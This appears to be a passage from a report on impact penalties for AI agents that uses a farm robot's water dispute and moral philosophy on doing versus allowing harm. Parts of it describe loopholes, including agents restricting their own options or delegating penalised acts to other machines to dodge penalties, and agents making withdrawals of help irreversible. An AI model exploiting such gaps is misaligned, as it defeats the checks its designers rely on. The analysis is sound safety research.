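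Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising reductions in the agent's own empowerment, but found that empowerment can stay the same when one option replaces another. An agent that swapped a dish of sushi for a vase might therefore incur no penalty for destroying the sushi. Similarly, the robot could avoid a penalty for closing the well by giving the neighbour control of something useless. To penalise that swap, a measure would have to value water more than the replacement, which brings back the problem of knowing what is good for the neighbour.

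### What a rollout leaves out

The dependent neighbour is in the same position as the vase in the shopping example. Krakovna and colleagues explain that, with a rollout, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then shuts the door. By the next step the baseline includes the vase's fall, so leaving the door open adds no penalty.

The same gap appears in Vika's car example, in which the agent has to brake at a red light to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

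| Agent's action | Stepwise baseline with rollout | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates at the start | Penalty for the predicted death | No penalty for the death yet |
| Drives through the light | No further penalty | Penalty for the death |
| Brakes at the light instead | Probably a further penalty | No penalty for the death |

Accelerating corresponds to closing the well, and driving through the light corresponds to stopping the pump. In both cases, the rollout counts the harm before it happens and then treats it as settled. The result would be worse without a rollout, because the agent would receive no penalty for the death at either point.

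This happens partly because a decrease-only rule never offsets a penalty with later gains. Under the signed rule, gains earn a bonus, so pumping on Tuesday, which raises the neighbour from 1 to 4 for one day, earns 0.3β. If the robot pumps every day from then on, the bonuses, discounted to Monday, total 0.3β × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 2.7β, which exactly cancels the original penalty. A robot that stops early loses the remaining bonuses. The signed rule would therefore make the total depend on whether the robot keeps helping, but it would no longer distinguish harming the neighbour from failing to help them.

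Vika proposes a hybrid for tasks with occasional rewards. The hybrid compares the agent with one that has done nothing since the last reward, and a rollout at each reward catches effects still to come. If the robot earned its reward at harvest and had closed the well earlier in the season, stopping the pump before the next harvest would leave the neighbour worse off than in the baseline, so the robot would have a reason to keep pumping. After the harvest, the closed well would be part of the baseline and the robot could stop. With a reward every day, the hybrid would be almost the same as the stepwise baseline.

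She also suggests computing a single penalty at the start, by comparing a forecast of the agent's whole plan with a forecast of inaction. This distinguishes the two uses of the closed well, because a plan to close it and pump for ever causes no loss, while a plan to close it and stop on Wednesday incurs a penalty of 3γ²β, or about 2.4β. The method needs a complete model of the environment, whereas an ordinary rollout only has to predict what follows from doing nothing. It also relies on the robot keeping to its plan. If the robot could revise the plan on Tuesday without a new penalty, it would do best to start with the plan to pump for ever and then switch.

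### Agents that restrict themselves

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, described a related fault called dynamic inconsistency. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit its own choices later. Armstrong warned that others can exploit such an agent, because it will give up reward for restrictions that bring it no real benefit.

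In his example, a robot in a gridworld earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Its attainable-utility penalty depends on how well it could reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red one. Each step changes how quickly the robot could reach the red button, so the penalties add up. A 46-step detour stays at least 7 squares away from the red button, which lowers the penalty but delays the reward.

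Armstrong then let the robot block itself from moving south for a while. Until the block ends, the robot can't reach the red button from anywhere on its route, so walking past the button no longer affects how soon it could get there. The robot incurs one penalty for the block and then takes the direct route without further penalty. It gives up an action it was never going to take, only to change the comparison. Variants of the trick also work with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines.

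Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, attributed the inconsistency to the deviation measure rather than the stepwise baseline, which resets at every turn. Attainable utility measures what the agent could achieve if it chose the best available actions, so the penalty changes when the agent removes an action. If the penalty depends only on the actual state and a baseline state, and neither involves a search for the best actions, it is an ordinary reward function and the agent has no motive to remove its own options. Armstrong added that an agent might, instead of deleting an action, put itself in a state where the action has no effect. Such an agent counts as formally consistent, although its behaviour is practically the same.

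An agent that can build other machines has a further loophole, because it may leave them to do what it would be penalized for doing itself.

The penalty on the farm is based on the neighbour's welfare, so Armstrong's result suggests that the robot has no reason to sacrifice anything to restrict itself merely to lower its penalty. But some restrictions require no sacrifice. Suppose the robot scraps its pump. It never pumps again in an inaction rollout, whether or not it has a pump, so the neighbour's forecast welfare is unchanged and the robot incurs no penalty. Yet scrapping the pump makes permanent a withdrawal that the robot's owner could have reversed the next morning. A penalty on attainable utility would count the scrapped pump, because the robot can no longer do what the pump allowed, but the size of that penalty wouldn't depend on how much the neighbour needed the water.

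## Comparing the result with moral views on wrongdoers, and changing the design

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot's penalty is 3β for closing its gate on a thief, 2β for locking its tank and zero for watching the thief's crop burn. Many people would rank these acts differently. Philosophers have debated when we may withdraw aid, defend property or refuse to rescue someone, and what people lose by doing wrong. Each debate suggests a different change to the penalty. The figures for these changes are this report's own calculations and, as before, assume a decrease-only measure and one action a day.

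### Withdrawing aid

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, asked when removing life-supporting aid is killing and when it is merely letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he counts it as letting die if the person removing the aid also provided it, and the aid either requires more from that person or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, he counts it as killing.

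In one of his cases, an accountant misunderstands his instructions and is about to sign away 10% of a client's income to save lives in a distant village, but the client telephones to stop him. In another, a firefighter places a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. Both the client and the enemy act, and people die as a result. But only the enemy seems to be a killer, because the client withholds their own money while the enemy removes aid that somebody else provided.

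The robot's ditch water resembles the client's money. It comes from the robot's side, which loses 1 a day for as long as the water flows, so on McMahan's account closing the gate is ceasing to help. By contrast, a flood wall that the robot built last year needs nothing more from the robot, and pulling it down while the river is high destroys the crop behind it. The plain baseline treats the two acts alike, with a penalty of 3β for cutting off the ditch water and 4β for destroying the crop.

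A designer can correct this by leaving the robot's continuing help out of the neighbour's measured welfare. If the ditch water isn't counted, the neighbour's welfare is 6 whether the gate is open or closed, so the penalty for closing it is 0. The designer has to leave the help out of both the baseline and the actual state. If the designer leaves it out of only the baseline, a neighbour with an open gate has a welfare of 9 against a baseline of 6, and the robot can do 3 units of damage to the crop without penalty.

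This change also penalises the trap in which the robot closes the neighbour's well and pumps water to replace it. If pumped water doesn't count, the neighbour's welfare falls from 4 to 1 on the day the well closes, and the robot incurs a penalty of 3β that day. Stopping the pump later adds no penalty. McMahan separates the earlier act from the later withdrawal of aid in much the same way. In a similar case, you infect someone with a deadly disease, keep them alive by connecting them to your body, and then disconnect yourself. McMahan counts disconnecting as letting the person die, but says it allows the earlier infection to become a killing.

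*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects that this account depends on a hidden moral judgement. McMahan says that a life-support machine that needs no further action may still not be self-sustaining, because it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, although whether aid sustains itself sounds like a question of fact. The paper suggests that he classes some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible, when the classification was supposed to be morally neutral.

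The critique's own test is what would have happened if the person had made no decision, for instance because they were unconscious. This is nearly the no-op, and it gives the same result for the gate, that closing it causes the loss. But according to the critique, causing a death is no harder to justify than allowing one. Its reasoning would therefore support the comparison in the plain baseline and count against the extra weight on caused losses.

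Ownership also causes trouble for McMahan's account when an executioner opens the trap door under an innocent man on a gallows. If the executioner owns the trap door, his property was holding the man up, so the account may imply that he merely let the man die. Likewise, a robot that could freely withdraw anything its owner provides could pull the owner's footbridge from under the neighbour.

Frances Kamm's account is easier to turn into a measure because it depends on what the victim loses. She argues that letting die can be more acceptable than killing partly because the victim loses only life they would have had through the agent's help at that time. A neighbour who falls from the footbridge loses much more than the use of the bridge, so a measure that left the bridge's benefit out of their welfare would still count the injury.

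The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put the removal of a barrier in a category of its own. They think people should give up more to avoid it than to avoid allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. A designer could copy this by giving withdrawn help half the usual weight, though that figure is arbitrary. The penalty for closing the gate would then be 1.5β, and over a single day the robot would close it if β were below 2/3, whereas at full weight β would have to be below 1/3.

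### Defence and entitlement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two ways to justify harming someone. In a lesser-evil justification, the victim keeps their right not to be harmed, but the harm prevents something much worse. An engineer who diverts a runaway trolley from five people into one workman may have this justification, and many people think the workman is owed compensation. A liability justification applies to a murderous attacker. He has no right against necessary defensive force in those circumstances, so he can't complain about it or claim compensation.

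An impact penalty can represent only the lesser-evil justification. The robot may impose a loss of h only if it gains more than βh. At β = 2, for example, it may impose a loss of 2 only for a gain above 4. The same β applies to the thief at the tank and the workman on the track, so both get the same protection.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. On the culpability account, the person must be to blame for the threat. On the responsibility account, a homeowner who reasonably but wrongly takes a visitor for an escaped murderer and aims a gun at him is liable even though she isn't to blame. Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account also covers someone the wind has blown down a well towards a person trapped at the bottom.

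The tank might lose water because the neighbour steals it at night, because the neighbour takes it after an old map wrongly shows the tank on their land, or because a cracked pipe drains it into their field while they sleep. Under the culpability account only the thief is liable, and under the responsibility account the neighbour with the map probably is too. These differences don't matter for the lock, because the water belongs to the owner in all three cases and keeping it in the tank takes nothing that the neighbour has a right to. The designer therefore needs only a rule about ownership to remove the penalty for locking, but needs a theory of liability to lower the penalty for damaging the crop.

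The corresponding change leaves wrongful takings out of the baseline. With the pump off, the neighbour's baseline welfare is 4, not 6. Locking the tank leaves it at 4, so the penalty is 0. If the robot damages the crop while the tank is open, their welfare is 4 + 2 − 3 = 3, which is 1 below the baseline, so the penalty is β. The table combines this change with the one for withdrawn help, using the gate.

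| Response | Plain stepwise baseline | Robot's help left out of both states | Takings also left out of the baseline | Takings also left out of both states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the gate | 3β | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock the tank | 2β | 2β | 0 | 0 |
| Damage the crop | 3β | 3β | β | 3β |

The robot now locks its tank at any β, because locking gains 1.5 and incurs no penalty. Even if damaging the crop would frighten the neighbour away for two days, the robot prefers the lock at every positive β, because only the damage incurs a penalty.

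The two right-hand columns differ because stolen water can make up for part of the damaged crop. If the stolen water counts in the actual state, a thief's crop has less protection than an honest neighbour's. *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* supports the higher figure. It argues that an aggressor loses only rights against injury that the defender knows will prevent the wrong, so necessity and proportionality limit which rights are lost. A lock would stop the theft, so the thief keeps full protection against damage to the crop. Some philosophers hold that a culpable attacker also loses protection against unnecessary but proportionate force. They could accept the lower figure.

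The robot may also be wrong about who owns the water. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the neighbour has a right to it. The designer could keep 20% of the water in the baseline, which raises the penalty for locking to 0.2 × 2β = 0.4β. The robot would still lock the tank if β were below 3.75.

Whether a warning counts as a threat also depends on the baseline. Suppose the robot tells the neighbour that it will stop pumping if they touch the tank. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, sets out Robert Nozick's view that a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of an act worse than they would be in the normal and expected course of events. The neighbour expects pumped water, so on this view the warning is a threat. Harry Frankfurt replied that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet is only making a poorer offer. He proposed a "subtraction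 baseline", which removes the proposer's contribution. This is close to an inaction baseline, and under it the robot is only proposing to stop a favour.

Nozick also considered a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating in return for some service. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline, which gives the right answer for the slave. It fails for the thief, who would prefer a baseline in which the raids continue, and critics have objected to giving the recipient's preference this role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer accepts several baselines and chooses between them depending on what is at issue. A designer could do the same, using entitlements to judge the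 lock and expectations to judge whether the neighbour had fair warning.

### Rescue

With either change, the robot still receives no penalty for the fire. Vika compared an agent that does nothing with one that was never deployed. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett rejected a similar comparison between people. He argued that we can learn something about your conduct from a drowning if you stand on the bank and watch, but not if you don't exist. He thought the two cases seem alike only because of a confusion.

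Philosophers who think doing harm is worse than allowing it can still accept duties to rescue. Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn treat the right to aid as real but weaker than the right against interference. Fiona Woollard explains the difference by arguing that our bodies and belongings would not really be ours if anyone in need could claim them, so morality has to let us allow some harms.

This defence is weaker for a machine. Kamm points out that reasons based on the agent's personal point of view may not apply to machines without subjective experience. The robot has no life of its own that constant rescues would take up. The owner's water still matters, but putting out the fire uses only 1 unit's worth.

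The theft doesn't obviously cancel the duty either. In his work on blame, T. M. Scanlon says that help in dire need is one of the things people can still claim no matter how badly they have behaved.

To reflect a duty of rescue, a designer could add a penalty for large losses that the robot allows. Let L be a loss that the robot didn't cause but could have prevented. With a limit of 3, the extra penalty is

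β × max(L − 3, 0)

The fire destroys a crop worth 4, so standing by lowers the robot's score by β, whether the neighbour is honest or a thief. Putting the fire out lowers the score by 1, so the robot does it if β is above 1.

The limit also stops the robot from doing too much harm to rescue someone. Suppose β = 2 and the robot can reach the fire only by crossing a third farmer's field. Without the limit, the penalty for standing by would be 8, and the robot would destroy up to 3.5 units' worth of that farmer's crop to save 4 units' worth of the neighbour's. With the limit, it would destroy no more than 0.5 units' worth. This keeps most of the priority that Foot and Quinn give to not harming people.

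But the robot has no reason to save more than the limit requires. If each unit of crop takes water worth 0.25 to save, then whenever β is above 0.25 the robot will save 1 unit and let the other 3 burn. The designer could instead drop the limit and put a weight of β/4 on every allowed loss. The penalty for letting the whole crop burn would still be β, and when β is above 1 the robot would save all of it. With this change, the robot would also have a reason to prevent small losses, including ones that people choose.

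Either version gives the robot some reason to interfere again. Suppose the neighbour ploughs in the whole crop to plant something else. Their measured welfare falls by 4, and the robot can avoid a penalty of β by blocking the plough. The limit protects small decisions, such as giving a quarter of the crop to a cousin, but leaves the robot an incentive to interfere in large ones. An exemption for chosen losses would help. Quinn's right against harm has the same exception, for people who wish to be harmed. The robot would have to distinguish a chosen loss from one that results from carelessness or pressure.

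Harms the robot itself set in motion are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a poisoner who poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the drinker. Nathan Hanna argues that she must warn this one person even if she could save five others from drowning instead, so failing to warn would be worse than an ordinary failure to rescue. Yet she may not run over an unconscious man to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink, so failing to warn isn't as bad as killing someone now.

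A lower limit would put the penalty in such cases between the penalties for allowing harm and for doing it directly. If the robot dug the channel that now threatens a crop worth 4, then with a limit of 1 the penalty for letting the field flood would be 3β, compared with β for someone else's fire and 4β for destroying the crop directly. With an inaction rollout, the robot would already have been penalized when it dug the channel, so the designer would have to cancel that penalty if the robot kept the water out.

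### Forfeiture

Scanlon distinguishes claims that depend on good relations from claims that don't. If someone wrongs you, you have reason to trust them less, to avoid new agreements with them and to be less ready to help with their projects, but the wrong doesn't give you permission to injure them. On this view, withdrawing help from a thief is a fitting response to the theft rather than a small injury that needs a large gain to justify it.

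The plain baseline can't express this because it ignores conduct. A designer could instead adapt the separate coefficients for each person that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed. The robot would earn a reward of b for each unit of benefit it gives the neighbour, and lose w for each unit of loss it causes them. Theft could reduce b to zero, but w would never fall below a floor f.

Pumping gives the neighbour 3 and takes 1 from the robot's side, so the robot pumps if 3b is above 1. With b = 0.5, it gains 0.5 a day by helping an honest neighbour. After a theft, b falls to 0 and pumping loses 1, so the robot stops. This makes the threat to stop helping credible, which it wasn't when the robot earned the same bonus for helping a thief. The penalty for damaging the crop is still at least 3f.

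Without a floor, the penalty could disappear or turn into a reward for harm, as happened with the reciprocal reward after a run of thefts. If a spiteful term again gives the robot a reward of c for each unit the thief loses, a floor of 1 keeps the crop safe until c exceeds about 1.33, compared with about 0.33 without a floor.

If the baseline still includes the stolen water, it is hard to choose a useful floor for w. Locking the tank incurs a penalty of 2w, so the robot will lock it only if w is below 0.75, and a w that low also weakens the crop's protection. Leaving stolen water out of both states avoids this conflict, because locking the tank then incurs no penalty and w can stay at its full value for everyone. Similarly, with a gate, the loss measure has to exclude the robot's own help. Otherwise, withdrawing that help will incur a penalty of at least 3f even when b is zero.

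A designer also has to decide how much a wrongdoer's share of the blame should matter. McMahan argues that if two people share responsibility for a threat and the burden of averting it can't be divided, the more responsible one should bear all of it, even if the difference is slight. Critics doubt that a slight difference can justify this. In his examples, a careful driver whose car goes out of control is liable to be killed, but someone whose phone, unknown to them, will detonate a bomb is not, though the driver had only a little more reason to foresee danger. The robot would have a similarly sharp threshold. It pumps at b = 0.34 and stops at b = 0.33, so the neighbour could lose 3 units of water a day because of a minor change in the robot's estimate of blame.

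It is also unclear whose wrongs should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "local view", on which people are liable only to harms that avert threats they helped to cause. In one case against this view, Evelyn and Fred each hire a killer to murder Wayne, who can survive only by using each of them as a shield against the other's killer. The local view forbids this, which many people find hard to believe. But if liability extends beyond the threats a person helped to cause, it is hard to say where it stops. In the farm example, the local view suggests that a neighbour who steals from the third farmer should keep the protection of their own tank against the robot. Whether they should lose the robot's help is a separate question, because Scanlon's conditional claims don't depend on self-defence.

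### The consequentialist objection

All four changes assume that it matters how a loss comes about, which consequentialists deny. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels (1979) defended what he called the Equivalence Thesis, that letting die is as bad as killing. He acknowledged that if the thesis is true, some of our ordinary moral convictions are mistaken.

In his best-known argument, James Rachels compares two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones arrives to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Rachels thought Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

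Kamm tests whether the two cases are morally equal by imagining that we could revive the child by killing the man responsible. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones, so the cases aren't equal. Shelly Kagan objects that even if the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in the bathroom cases, it might matter elsewhere. Rachels's conclusion follows only if each moral factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount wherever it appears.

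Kagan's point also applies to the penalty formula, which adds β for each unit of caused loss regardless of the circumstances. If moral factors interact, no single value of β can be right for every case. Making the coefficients depend on a person's conduct allows for one kind of interaction, but a designer would have to anticipate the others.

A different doubt comes from experiments in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between treatments for a disease expected to kill 600. When the treatments were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same treatments were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain outcome. People seem to dislike a loss more than a missed gain, and the wording can change which of the two they take an outcome to be.

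Fitting a timer to the pump has the same effect on the neighbour's water. So our conviction that doing harm is worse than allowing it may depend on how we frame a case. Kamm answers with an example in which everyone stands to lose. A driver is taking five healthy people to be protected from a plague of poisonous snakes and can arrive in time only by running over someone in the road. Running that person over still seems wrong.

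McMahan hoped that a clearer account of killing and letting die would help to defend the distinction between them, but he suspected that the intuitions behind it might prove poorly grounded. In a passage quoted on the page *doing and allowing*, he asks whether the way someone acts on one occasion can really matter more than a whole life that would otherwise be lost.

A designer who agrees with the consequentialists should use the signed rule. They would also have to accept that the robot might destroy most of a third farmer's crop on the way to the fire.

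Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if causing harm is much worse than allowing it, we should do as little as possible, because almost anything we do will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future. This resembles the paralysis that Lindner and colleagues predicted for an agent that compares exact futures at a high β. Charlotte Unruh replies that causing harm is harder to justify only when the act raises someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. A penalty based on forecasts roughly matches her condition because it ignores changes the agent could not predict.

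### Alternatives to the no-op

A designer could replace the no-op with a simple trained policy, as Alex Turner suggested, instead of correcting it case by case. The table shows how much depends on the choice of default. Each row assumes a different default in the pump example, on a day when the neighbour tries to steal.

| What the default policy does | Neighbour's baseline welfare | Stop pumping | Lock the tank | Damage the crop |
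|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | 2β | 3β |
| Pumps for everyone | 9 | 3β | 5β | 6β |
| Locks the tank | 4 | 0 | 0 | β |
| Damages the crop | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A default policy trained on a generous owner's records leads to a large penalty for withdrawal, while one trained on a vengeful owner's records leads to no penalty for revenge. Turner wanted the default to represent what should normally happen, but a policy trained on past behaviour represents only what did happen.

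*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines the harm rate as the probability that a person does worse under the chosen action than they would have under the reference action. In an example with four patients and two decisions, surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but does worse than medication in half the cases. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

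The paper also applies the idea to a school that must choose between expulsion, detention and tutoring for a badly behaved pupil. The robot's problem is similar, and a designer could use the mildest response as the reference. But a harm rate ignores the size of a loss. Locking the tank and damaging the crop are both certain to leave the thief worse off than doing nothing would, so both have a harm rate of 1 and a penalty of β. The paper's second measure, harm value, is 2 for locking the tank and 3 for damaging the crop.

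Either measure is hard to estimate because nobody sees what would have happened to the same person under the other action. The method therefore requires an assumption about how closely the two outcomes are correlated, and the paper recommends trying a range of assumptions.

Causal definitions of harm can take the default from social norms, as Richens and colleagues do in *Counterfactual harm* and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern do in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. If the local norm is that nobody owes a thief water and nobody may empty another person's tank, the neighbour's default is 4, whether the robot has a pump or a gate, so stopping the water and locking the tank are harmless. If years of watering have created an obligation to everyone, including thieves, the default is 7 and doing either harms the neighbour. These definitions make the disagreement explicit, but the designer still has to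 settle it.

It may also be hard to check which default an agent has learned. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that observers can't infer from behaviour alone how much harm an AI system believes its decisions cause. They illustrate the wider problem with a medical system that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments. Two internal models fit everything the observers have seen, but the system would recommend opposite treatments under each model for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two robots might likewise behave identically towards every thief in testing and still differ over what a new thief is owed.

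*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* judges outcomes by the designer's preferences. Its baseline is the return the designer can expect, under those preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. Anything lower is detrimental. A broken vase would meet that test without being a catastrophe, so the paper adds a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The further an outcome falls from the baseline towards that point, the more catastrophic it is. An owner who cares about the water would probably count a locked tank as an improvement. But if the owner doesn't care about the neighbour, the burnt crop wouldn't count as detrimental either, so the neighbour's protection depends on the owner's preferences.

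Adding moral content doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. D’Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI system could follow a respectable moral theory and still be dangerous, even if the theory gives great weight to avoiding harm. When safety and morality conflict and the stakes are catastrophic, he would put safety first, because safety measures are usually reversible and we can't be sure that the system has the right moral principles or applies them correctly. He is concerned with threats to humanity, but his reasons also bear on smaller harms. If the robot stops pumping or locks its tank because of a false accusation, it can reverse that decision the next day, but it can't restore a crop it has ruined. This favours removing the penalties for withdrawal and locking while keeping the full 3β for damage.

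Researchers have disagreed about how much of this content impact measures need. In the discussion under Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that a measure must include the judgment that a pedestrian's death is bad and a pigeon taking flight is fine. Vika answered that a measure of lost options could distinguish the two, since the death removes more options, though she doubted that designers could avoid such judgments entirely. She thought agents might learn some of them from how people have arranged the world. On a farm, for example, a fence or a padlock is evidence of ownership, but it is unclear who owns an unlocked tank beside a shared ditch.

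Turner thought that a clean solution for stopping an AI system from seizing power would not need knowledge of what people value, but that completely preventing ordinary side effects would, because some are bad only in light of those values. A dispute over water involves side effects of this kind. To set the penalty for a locked tank at 0 or 2β, someone has to decide whose water it is, and impact measures were meant to spare designers that kind of decision.
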